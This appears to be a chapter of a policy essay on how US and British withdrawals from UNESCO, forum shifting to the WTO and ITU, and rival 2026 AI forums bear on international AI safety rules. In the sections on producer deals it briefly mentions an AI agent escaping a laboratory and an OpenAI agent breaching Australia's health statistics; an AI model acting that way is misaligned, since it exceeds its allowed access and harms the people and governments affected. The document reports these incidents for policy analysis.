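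In February 1985, the Board invited the United States to resume its participation as soon as possible, recommended that no other member pay higher dues to cover the gap, and told M'Bow to cut spending on staff and administration and to seek voluntary gifts.

M'Bow's report also described how the International Labour Organisation (ILO) had managed while the United States was out of it, from 1977 to 1980. The ILO cut its programme by $36.6 million, or 21.7 per cent, and its staff by the equivalent of 302 officials. The remaining staff accepted a pay cut of about 2 per cent for six months, and governments gave an extra $6.5 million. The ILO balanced its budget, and the United States returned after just over two years.

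Britain gave notice on 5 December 1984 and left at the end of 1985. It acknowledged progress on reform but named nine areas where it wanted more. Other members, including some Western ones, accused it of relying on misleading information from Jean Gerard, the American ambassador to UNESCO, who had made a secret lobbying trip that November. Singapore left at the same time as Britain, but no other member followed.

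West Germany agreed that reform was urgent but stayed to work for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within*. The newspaper reported that Western countries together paid at least 69 per cent of UNESCO's budget. After the United States left, the remaining Western countries still paid well over half of the rest. Once Britain had also left, M'Bow could not assume that the others would all stay. Fear of further exits probably gave the reformers more influence than the loss of American money did.

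### What changed, and what would have changed anyway

Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist who wanted to reform UNESCO's management, replaced M'Bow in 1987. In 1989 UNESCO adopted a New Communication Strategy. *The MacBride Report, 25 Years Later* (De Moragas et al., 2005) describes it as a return to defending the free flow of information, combined with training for developing countries. The strategy acknowledged imbalances but did not examine their causes. Nordenstreng writes that in the 1990s nobody at UNESCO was even supposed to mention the new order.

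Mayor's staff seem to have worried about American opinion. In 1987 Seán MacBride wrote a preface to a critical history of relations between the United States and UNESCO, but he died before the book came out in 1989. Nordenstreng says UNESCO obstructed and delayed the book because it embarrassed Mayor, the new Director-General.

The Cold War was also ending by then. In October 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, blamed his own country for an "exaggerated ideological approach" that had undermined tolerance at UNESCO. Many of the changes therefore have more than one plausible cause.

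| Change | Evidence that the exit caused it | Evidence for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-growth budget recommended, 1984 | The Board acted during the American notice period | Other large contributors had also wanted slower growth |
| M'Bow replaced, 1987 | American officials had criticised him personally | His term was due to end that year |
| New Communication Strategy, 1989 | Mayor was trying to repair UNESCO's reputation in the West | Moscow had already changed its position |
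| New order dropped from the programme, around 1990 | UNESCO dropped it more completely than the General Assembly did | The Soviet bloc was collapsing and the Non-Aligned Movement was weakening |
| Quarter of the staff cut, from 1999 | Washington had said that reform could bring it back | Almost fifteen years had passed since the exit |

The General Assembly offers a rough comparison with UNESCO, because the United States never left it. The Assembly's language on the new order also weakened, so the demand for a new order would probably have faded at UNESCO even if the Americans had stayed. But the Assembly still mentioned the order after UNESCO had stopped, and the American withdrawal may explain that difference.

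The order survived at UNESCO until the end of the 1980s, which also suggests that the withdrawals did not end it. Nordenstreng attributes its rise to the combined strength of the socialist and developing countries, and its fall to the breakup of both groups. The withdrawals did more to change how UNESCO was run and who ran it. I think they also made the secretariat less willing to defend the order once it had lost the votes.

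The United States stayed out for years after UNESCO began to reform. In 1993 GAO reported that UNESCO's members and managers had shown commitment to reform, and the State Department recommended rejoining. In 1995 President Clinton wrote to Mayor that UNESCO had made great strides but that the United States could not afford to return. Britain rejoined in 1997 after a change of government. Koïchiro Matsuura, a Japanese diplomat who became Director-General in 1999, abolished half of UNESCO's divisions and half of its senior posts. President Bush announced the American return in September 2002, in the speech asking the General Assembly for support against Iraq. The United States rejoined on 1 October 2003, almost nineteen years after it left, and Singapore came back in 2007.

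Shultz had written that "sufficient reform in the future" could lead the United States to rejoin. UNESCO's members made many of the changes he wanted, but the United States did not return until ten years after the State Department was satisfied. Governments that weaken a safety commitment to win back a major power should not count on a prompt return.

### Why Washington left

Nordenstreng says the Reagan administration left UNESCO to warn other governments that the leading Western powers would not let themselves be outvoted, and that neither the new information order nor M'Bow was the main reason. The Soviet Union and the Non-Aligned Movement had weakened, and in his view the administration no longer needed to bargain with majorities in international organisations and preferred to deal with countries one at a time. He quotes a former Carter administration official who called UNESCO "the Grenada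 of the United Nations", after the small Caribbean island that American troops had invaded in 1983.

Some American remarks support him. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the UN, complained that "those who pay the bill don't have the votes", according to Time. Newell's demand for safeguards for the Western minority concerned voting power more than any particular programme. Lasater (1984) made the conservative case for leaving in *UNESCO*, a Heritage Foundation paper, arguing in part that the decision was already having a good effect on the rest of the UN.

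Other evidence counts against a general retreat from international organisations. The United States stayed in the other UN agencies, and Shultz assured the UN Secretary-General that leaving UNESCO was not the start of a wider withdrawal. The State Department planned to spend $47 million through 18 American and international agencies on work like UNESCO's, including several of UNESCO's own programmes. The United States also kept an observer mission in Paris, which it would not have needed if it had simply disliked negotiating with majorities.

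The official reasons also deserve some weight. One of the three public complaints was hostility to the free market and the free press, and a government message in the Reagan Library cites both the new information order and UNESCO's budget growth, which it describes as unique among UN agencies. But the Americans had stayed in UNESCO through the fight over state responsibility for the media, which ended in 1978, so the information order alone can't explain the timing of their withdrawal.

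Domestic politics explains more of the US decision to leave UNESCO. Congress had frozen the total it would pay to five international organisations, and leaving UNESCO allowed the United States to pay the other four in full. Newspapers that had campaigned against the new information order made the decision easier to defend. The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal all approved, as did Walter Mondale, who became Reagan's Democratic opponent in 1984.

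Nordenstreng's explanation is strongest on why Washington was willing to lose its vote over $3.5 million. The information order served mainly as a reason that American voters and editors would accept. This distinction matters for AI because if the objection is to being outvoted, softening a safety text will not remove it.

### How often leaving works

The most systematic evidence on withdrawals comes from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), which counts 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. Some were suspensions, and 387 were voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year, and the rate has not risen. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, and when their power is declining. Populist and nationalist governments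 are not systematically more likely to leave.

Some scholars see withdrawal mainly as a form of bargaining. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back. The threat can work when the demand is specific. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself and then cancelled its notice.

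They judge that organisations sometimes reform after a member leaves but that exit alone rarely causes deep change, though they give no overall figure for how often exit leads to reform. UNESCO's earlier history fits this. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left in 1952–53, accusing it of serving one side in the Cold War, and returned in 1954. South Africa gave notice in 1955 over UNESCO's publications on race. Portugal left at the end of 1972 over resolutions on its African colonies and came back in September 1974, after a revolution in Lisbon overthrew its dictatorship. UNESCO did not give up its position on race or colonies for any of these countries, but none of them paid close to a quarter of its budget.

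When whaling countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission in 1959, it adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. In 1982 the commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. Canada left that year and Iceland left ten years later, but the commission kept the ban. Japan did not decide to leave until 2018. A rule can evidently survive the departure of the states it restricts most, although those states may then be free to ignore it.

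Leaving also has disadvantages. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links withdrawal to lower investor confidence, a smaller chance of election to the Security Council and less willingness among other states to sign treaties with the country that left. Material losses were small on average. The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI safety, have less to lose because they have permanent seats on the Security Council.

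Organisations usually survive a member's withdrawal. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that they are more likely to change than to collapse, and *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, finds that the change often makes those organisations stronger. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that other members are more likely to leave after a powerful state does, and that the loss of founding members raises the risk that an organisation will cease to exist. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other European and Pacific countries followed within five years.

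These findings have limits when applied to AI governance. The data come mostly from news reports, which may miss quiet exits from obscure bodies. They cover only formal organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, which leaves out the Panel and the Dialogue. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), the two scholars also say that they did not study how organisations adapt to an exit, and that recent departures may differ from the historical pattern. An average across several hundred exits is also a weak guide to what one superpower will do.

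The American exit of 1984 only partly fits their results. The United States had become an outlier at UNESCO, as they would expect. But they find that declining powers leave, whereas Nordenstreng thinks the United States left because it was getting stronger. Both could be right, since American influence in the General Conference had shrunk as the membership grew, even while American power recovered elsewhere.

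### The exits of 2018 and 2026

The United States has now decided to leave UNESCO three times, and each time the dispute has been about different things.

| Notice | Exit | Main reasons given | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1983 | End of 1984 | Politicisation, hostility to a free press and market, budget growth | October 2003 |
| October 2017 | End of 2018 | Bias against Israel, among other complaints | 2023 |
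| July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | Palestine's membership, "divisive" causes, focus on the Sustainable Development Goals | None yet |

The information order was no longer an issue in 2017. Press freedom groups, whose predecessors had mostly fought UNESCO in the 1970s, condemned the American departure. Courtney Radsch of the Committee to Protect Journalists said that UNESCO played a critical role in keeping journalists safe and warned that authoritarian governments could fill the gap, according to Global Issues' *Press Freedom Groups Condemn U.S. Withdrawal from UNESCO* (2017). The United States rejoined under President Biden in 2023, partly to prevent China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence.

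The latest US exit gives other members little to negotiate about. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that administrations of both parties have opposed UNESCO's decision to admit Palestine. Members could hardly reverse that decision, and most developing countries would not give up the development goals. In 1984 the Board could at least offer Washington a smaller budget.

UNESCO was also better prepared, and each withdrawal has left it less vulnerable to the next. *US to leave UNESCO, drawing global rebuke* (Zhou, 2025) reports that UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, called the decision "regrettable" but "anticipated". WACC's *US exit from UNESCO underscores need for civil society to step up* reports that UNESCO had reduced its dependence on American money after the earlier departures.

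### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, while the United States was outside the organisation. Members had one year to submit it to their national authorities, and that deadline had passed by the time the United States rejoined in 2023. Since then, the United States has at most been required to report to UNESCO on the Recommendation, and any such duty ends with its membership on 31 December 2026.

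The exit will therefore change little in American law or in the conduct of American companies. It will keep American delegates from voting on any revision of the Recommendation, which may suit other members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members of the World Health Organization might not have agreed on a pandemic treaty if the United States had still been negotiating, but that a treaty reached without it may cover fewer countries. The Recommendation has the same weakness, since the United States, one of the two leading AI powers, had no part in adopting it and will soon have no duties under it.

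A treaty would have given more protection because, as M'Bow explained in his 1985 report, a state that leaves UNESCO remains a party to the conventions it has ratified. The United States remained bound by the World Heritage Convention and by UNESCO's convention on stolen cultural property, although it no longer paid for the staff who administered them. A government can still withdraw from a treaty, but it has to do so separately. If states ever agree on a duty to test AI models, they could make it harder to escape by putting it in a separate convention instead of attaching it to membership of an agency.

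### Who could stop the Panel and the Dialogue

No state can withdraw from the Panel, because its members are individuals. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States has no membership to give up in some of them, such as the United Nations University, because they have no member states. To end its formal connection with the Panel, the United States would have to leave the UN, and so lose its veto in the Security Council.

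The United States could refuse to attend the Dialogue, but its absence could not block a co-chairs' summary. A boycott would do more damage to any later attempt to agree on safety rules, because the country that produces most of the strongest models would be missing. Washington could also discourage American developers from sharing evidence with the Panel.

A refusal to pay would affect different kinds of funding differently. The General Assembly can approve spending from the UN's regular budget over American objections, and every member then owes its assessed share. But the United States has delayed or withheld payments to the UN and several of its agencies, and because the UN can't spend dues it hasn't received, such shortfalls force savings across the whole organisation. Congress could also attach conditions to the payments, as it did over the licensing of journalists.

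Voluntary funds are less secure but easier to replace. A yearly report and a two-day meeting should cost far less than the $43 million a year that UNESCO lost, and a few willing governments could probably cover an American share. It may be harder to pay for poorer delegations' travel and preparation, the concern that led Zambia to abstain in November.

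## Where rules were made outside the UN forum

A government that expects to lose a vote in one organisation can take the subject to another without leaving the first. John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos called this forum shifting in *Global Business Regulation* (2000), and described it as a strategy open mainly to the most powerful states. In the General Assembly, Luxembourg's vote counts the same as America's. In trade talks, a country with a large market can offer or refuse access to it, and in a club of suppliers, whoever owns the technology largely decides who joins. Moving the subject also changes who negotiates, and trade ministers have different priorities from information ministers and often more power at home.

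The other governments still have to follow, and they will if the new forum controls something they want or if they would lose something they already have by staying out.

### Satellite television after the vote

By 1982 the UN's committee on outer space had spent ten years looking for a rule on satellite television that both the United States and its critics could accept. The committee had written five space treaties by consensus but could not agree on this rule. Supporters of a strict rule took their text to the General Assembly, which adopted it as resolution 37/92 on 10 December 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States had been alone in voting against in the test vote of 1972, but this time Britain, West Germany, Japan and most of Western Europe joined it, while Canada, France and Sweden abstained.

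The majority had wanted prior consent, but the word "consent" does not appear in the principles. A state that planned a service for viewers in another country had to notify that country without delay and consult it promptly if the country asked. The state could start the service only after that, and "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that conformed to the rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications. Opponents saw this as a consent requirement, because a country could block the service by refusing every arrangement. The principles also said that states should bear international responsibility for broadcasts by companies under their jurisdiction. UNESCO's negotiators had removed the same idea from the Mass Media Declaration four years earlier.

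The resolution was not binding, and satellite companies found a way around the treaty rules that bound their governments. In 1977 an ITU conference gave most countries in Europe and Africa five television channels each, with beams shaped to cover their own territory. The ITU's regulations also required states to keep a television satellite's signal over other countries as weak as practicable unless those countries agreed to a stronger one. But these rules applied only to frequencies for broadcasting satellites. In the 1980s receivers improved so much that a household dish could pick up television from ordinary telecommunications satellites. Luxembourg, which had voted against the resolution, licensed a company that launched such a satellite, Astra, in December 1988. Its commercial channels soon reached homes across Western Europe.

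In October 1989, the European Community adopted a directive that required each member to let in television from the others if the broadcasts met common standards on matters such as advertising and the protection of minors. Several member governments had rejected a duty to consult the whole world, yet they accepted closer regulation with neighbours whose press laws resembled their own.

Elsewhere, governments acted alone. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993, and Saudi Arabia and Iran banned them soon afterwards, with limited success. China also had a market that broadcasters wanted to enter. In 1994 Rupert Murdoch's Star TV, based in Hong Kong, dropped the BBC's news channel from its service to China after the channel had angered Beijing. Smaller countries that had voted for the resolution had no comparable market.

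### The move to trade law

In the early 1980s developing countries were also asking for weaker patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, another UN agency where each member has one vote. When those talks stalled, American drug, software and film companies persuaded the US government to raise the subject in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty under which countries negotiated lower tariffs. A new round of GATT talks began in Uruguay in 1986 and covered services and intellectual property, despite opposition led by India and Brazil.

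The round ended in Marrakesh in April 1994 with the creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and two agreements that covered much of the ground UNESCO had fought over. Under the agreement on services, each government lists the sectors it will open to foreign companies and then has to keep them open. An annex obliges governments to let foreign companies in those sectors use the public telephone and data networks on reasonable terms. The agreement on intellectual property sets minimum standards, including copyright for films and software and twenty-year patents. Governments have to write these standards into law and enforce them in their own courts. A state that thinks another has broken either agreement can take the case to a WTO panel. If it wins and the other state does not comply, it may raise tariffs on that state's goods.

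Developing countries that had wanted the UN to restrain foreign media companies thus accepted binding duties that protected those companies' property. They had several reasons:

- The negotiators made the round a single package. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT once the new organisation existed, so a country that refused the rules on patents would also have lost its existing protection against tariffs.
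- Rich countries promised to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and to cut some barriers to farm products.
- Refusal already had a price. In 1988 the United States put punitive tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines. A WTO panel seemed safer than another unilateral decision in Washington.
- The rules left some room. Governments could open few service sectors, and most developing countries got until 2000 to apply the main rules on intellectual property, with longer for the poorest.
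- Many of these governments had changed their economic policies after the debt crisis of the 1980s and now wanted foreign investment.

Some of this was coercion, and a critic would say much of it was. But the comparison with UNESCO is useful because the same states faced demands from the same powers in both forums. UNESCO's members could not penalize a government that ignored a declaration, while WTO members could raise tariffs on the exports of a government that broke its commitments. The result also depended on the size of a country's market. The European Community and Canada made almost no commitments on film and television, and the United States had to accept this. France and Canada therefore kept more control over foreign programmes through trade law than Tanzania had gained at UNESCO.

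Trade negotiators have since turned to digital rules. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 stops the three governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, although a regulator may ask for it in a specific investigation. In July 2024, after five years of talks, Australia, Japan and Singapore circulated a "stabilised text" on electronic commerce on behalf of a group of WTO members (WTO, *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce*, 2024). The text has no rule on source code. The United States had stopped supporting such a rule the year before.

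A duty to let outsiders test AI models could conflict with clauses of this kind. Testers who only put questions to a model do not need its source code, but inspectors checking how a developer trained it might. Governments negotiating a testing duty at the UN would have to check that their trade ministries had not already made conflicting commitments.

### The World Summit and Dubai

The demands of the 1970s came back once the internet had become a mass medium. Masmoudi, who had sat on the MacBride Commission, wrote in 2005 that the debate had not ended and that civil society groups had taken up many of the Commission's positions. Around that time, the ITU organised the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005.

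In Geneva, governments adopted a declaration that reaffirmed press freedom and treated access to technology as a matter of infrastructure, affordability, training and local content. Developing countries also wanted money, and Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund. Rich countries insisted that contributions be voluntary, and the fund never raised much.

The main dispute in Tunis was over the internet's address system, which ICANN, a Californian non-profit organisation, ran under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted governments collectively to have more control, and the European Union moved partway towards their position shortly before the meeting. The United States refused. The governments left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where states, companies and campaigners discuss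 policy without making decisions. The United States gave up its contract in 2016, and oversight passed to ICANN and its mix of companies, engineers, campaigners and governments rather than to the UN.

In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) count the absence of a treaty among the summit's successes. They argue that flexible principles let governments adapt policy to local conditions, and that the UN should not run AI standards bodies. They concede that critics have long faulted the summit process for its few tangible results and weak accountability. They want the Dialogue to produce commitments from governments and companies and to track progress openly. Pielemeier and Hickok work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Meta, so their preference for light rules is unsurprising. Light rules are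 also easier to defend for the internet of 2005, when a slow response to a problem seldom put lives at risk, than for AI systems that might help someone make a pathogen.

The forum has at least lasted. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a review of the summit by consensus and made the forum's mandate permanent.

Some governments sought binding rules at the World Conference on International Telecommunications, which the ITU held in Dubai in December 2012 to revise a 1988 treaty on telephone and telegraph traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed extending the treaty to the internet and recognising each state's right to regulate the internet within its borders. Western governments and Google campaigned against this as a UN takeover. Negotiators moved the language on the internet into a non-binding resolution, but the treaty still contained articles on network security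 and bulk electronic messages, which the United States thought governments could use to justify controls on content.

After the conference voted to add a line on states' access to international telecommunications, the American delegation announced it would not sign. Eighty-nine states signed and 55 others entitled to sign did not, including Britain, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union. The 1988 treaty still applies between signatories and non-signatories. The revision changed little about how the internet works, because the companies that ran most of its services were based in countries that had not signed. Supporters of an AI treaty would face the same problem if the United States stayed out, and a worse one if China did too.

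### Four forums for AI in 2026

The United States and China have both taken AI governance to other bodies, for different reasons. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Trump administration wants to set standards in practice by exporting American technology, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes countering Chinese influence in international bodies a goal. CSIS thinks China supports the UN because consensus there would dilute American influence, but China has also founded an organisation of its own.

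Four forums matter most for safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figures for Pax Silica, the American-led group on chips and AI. The figures for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) come from Xinhua.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it binds members to | Content on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the European Union | Nothing legally | Voluntary reports by AI companies, and promises on children |
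| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Nothing legally | Little, since its subject is the supply chain |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, led by China | A treaty with yearly dues, once three states ratify | A general aim of addressing risks |
| US–China talks | Two governments | No detailed public commitment | A channel for AI incidents, and talk of "joint guardrails" |

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers and a framework for companies to report how they follow it. Ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to it in the leaders' June texts from Évian, France. The leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to lunch, and discussed incident sharing. Their firmest commitments on AI were about children, including age-appropriate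 chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The G7 does little to weaken the UN's role in AI governance because its members have promised so little. Its Hiroshima reports could also be useful to the UN. Companies already fill them in, so a UN text asking developers everywhere for the same information would require little extra work from those companies. Governments outside the G7 would want a say in the questions first.

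The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Ten partners joined in June 2026, among them the European Union, Germany, Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. The group has no public roadmap, and several people at the policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wondered what it offered its members. Many signatories apparently wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the strongest American models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. That gives Washington leverage, as access to the US market did in 1994. It could ask partners to adopt safety tests in return for chips and models. But at the group's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that took a pro-growth approach.

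One of the group's projects might still help with safety. The State Department is offering between $1 million and $50 million for each of three agreements, and plans a pilot with Panama's ports and customs service to record where shipments of chips and AI equipment come from. The pilot is meant to speed up trade, but its records would be a start for anyone enforcing an agreement to limit or monitor very large training runs, who would need to know where the chips were.

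Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Some participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO an exercise in optics with few African members. They were wrong about the membership, since African states made up about a third of the first signatories.

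Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 2 lists four purposes. Three concern access to AI, cooperation and a non-discriminatory environment for development. The fourth is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The wording is close to that of the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which the United States drafted. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and gives it functions such as matching suppliers with buyers, building capacity, supporting open-source work and aligning members' rules and technical standards. The functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models or investigating accidents.

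Chinese officials have been open about WAICO's limits. Xinhua reported three days after the signing that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. With this promise, the founders answered in advance the argument that rules would be a barrier to development. A member could still argue that some constraints are necessary, but it would have to persuade the others.

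WAICO's Council, in which every member sits, can decide without consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two thirds of the members present and voting are enough. Two thirds of the membership must attend, so with 38 members, as few as 18 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of 26. Magliveras thinks that the organisation could produce binding rules without a further treaty. China could be outvoted, which Washington has never accepted in a body that it founded to govern its own technology. But China is the host, the promoter and by far the strongest AI power among the members, and any member can leave with a year's notice. The rules also allow gifts from companies if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's work, so Chinese developers could help fund the body that aligns standards for their products.

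WAICO is not yet fully established, because its agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first state to do so.

Accounts differ on whether WAICO competes with the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, and reports Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. The agreement makes "convergence" with the UN process one of WAICO's functions, and António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two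 may well compete on capacity-building, because a government that gets training and models from Shanghai has less need for the UN's unfunded Global Fund for AI. They do not yet compete on safety, because the UN has nothing there for WAICO to take over.

Some countries take part in more than one of these clubs, so the clubs are less separate than talk of rival blocs suggests. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica and also signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7's discussions in June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai a month later.

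**The United States and China.** In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation called this a narrow deal, and described governance as moving on two other levels as well, through coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal processes. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreeing that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders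 agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

A spoken agreement that one side describes without details fails the test of specificity. The channel is more promising, but it doesn't oblige either government to report any particular event unless both have agreed on what counts as an incident and how quickly they must report it. The talks don't reduce the role of the UN's new bodies on military AI, because those bodies' terms exclude the subject. They could reduce that role on civilian incidents if Washington and Beijing decided that a private channel between them was enough.

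### The case for a deal between producers

Several arguments support starting with the two countries that produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. An agreement between them would cover most of the conduct that a safety commitment needs to change. Two delegations can finish a text without giving up parts of it to win the support of 191 others. They can also share information that they would never put before the General Assembly, such as a detailed account of how an agent escaped from a laboratory, which might help someone repeat the escape.

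The Cold War provides some precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The duty was narrow, and each side wanted the other to keep it. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of wider talks had failed. They opened the treaty to every state, and more than a hundred signed within months. But France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. A deal between today's leaders in AI might have the same trouble with the next country or company to catch up.

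The United States also has some of the arrangements it would need. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. A government centre for AI standards has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If China had similar access to its own developers, the two governments could compare methods and results without opening their companies to foreign inspectors. But the American framework is voluntary, and Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing.

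Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. On that view, slowing talks between the two countries to include more states would help nobody.

### The case for including the states that bear the harm

A producers' agreement can miss cases like the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's health statistics, where the developer was American and the victim Australian. Even a perfectly working line between Washington and Beijing would not have been meant for alerting Canberra. A poorer government could easily take longer to notice such a breach.

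Producers also choose which risks to take seriously. American and Chinese officials worry about cyberattacks on their own infrastructure and about each other's weapons. They have less reason to test whether a model will help someone commit mobile-money fraud in Swahili. The two countries share some commercial interests against everyone else. They could agree, for example, to stop companies from publishing powerful open-weight models. The safety grounds might be genuine, but poorer countries would lose their cheapest route to independence without having had a say. The patent rules of 1994 are a warning. They bound nearly everyone, but the countries that owned most of the patents had the largest part in writing them, and poorer governments spent the following years trying to loosen them for medicines.

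Exclusion can also make a rule less effective. People can misuse a model from any country, and governments that had no part in an agreement have little reason to help enforce it or to report the misuse they see.

The response to Chernobyl offers a way to combine the two approaches. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union's neighbours learned of it from a Swedish power station that had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a state that has a nuclear accident to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, other states that the accident might physically affect. States without nuclear facilities can also join the convention and have a right to be told of such accidents.

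An AI version would ask Washington and Beijing to share a report of an incident with any government whose people or systems it had affected. They would withhold the technical details but give that government enough to protect itself. They could then take their agreed definition of an incident to the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, where Yoshua Bengio's request for a common definition is likely to come up again. Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the General Assembly has authorised only that one further session, whereas the Panel has a three-year term. If the two powers have no definition to present by then, the other states may also need to negotiate for another meeting at which to receive it.

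## Which treaties called barriers to development held, and why

One failed campaign at UNESCO is a weak basis for a forecast about AI. Governments have called other agreements barriers to development. Of these, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have held for decades, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change mostly did not hold. Four factors help explain the difference: which countries bore the burden, what those countries got in return, whether others could check compliance, and whether the leading producers agreed.

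### The ozone fund that brought in China and India

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam for decades before scientists found that these chemicals destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production and consumption of CFCs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before complying.

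China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, used 88 per cent of CFCs, and neither government saw why it should pay to repair the damage. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) quotes a Chinese environment official who expected his country to suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but who called modernisation "so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals. Indian officials feared they would come to depend on substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

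China and India had some bargaining power. China had twelve CFC factories, India had four, and both countries wanted many more refrigerators. According to Pfluger, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled production from its 1986 level even if all four had kept to the Protocol's terms.

The parties met in London in June 1990 to settle the matter. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), from the UN Environment Programme, shows that the 60 existing parties already accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption. UNEP's head nevertheless told them that without incentives for newly industrialising countries "there could be no meaningful Protocol". One developing country complained that it was turning investors away because of its CFC quota. The parties agreed on these terms:

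- A fund of $160 million for 1991–93 would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. It could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined.
- Rich countries would contribute according to the UN's scale of dues, and no country would pay more than a quarter. The American share was $13.3 million a year.
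- Developing countries would hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's committee. If consensus failed, a decision would need a majority of each group as well as two thirds overall.
- A developing country that could not comply because money or technology had not arrived could say so. The others could not then start proceedings against it until they had met to consider its case.

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993, and they planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs from those countries as well. If China had stayed out, a Chinese refrigerator maker could have lost its foreign customers.

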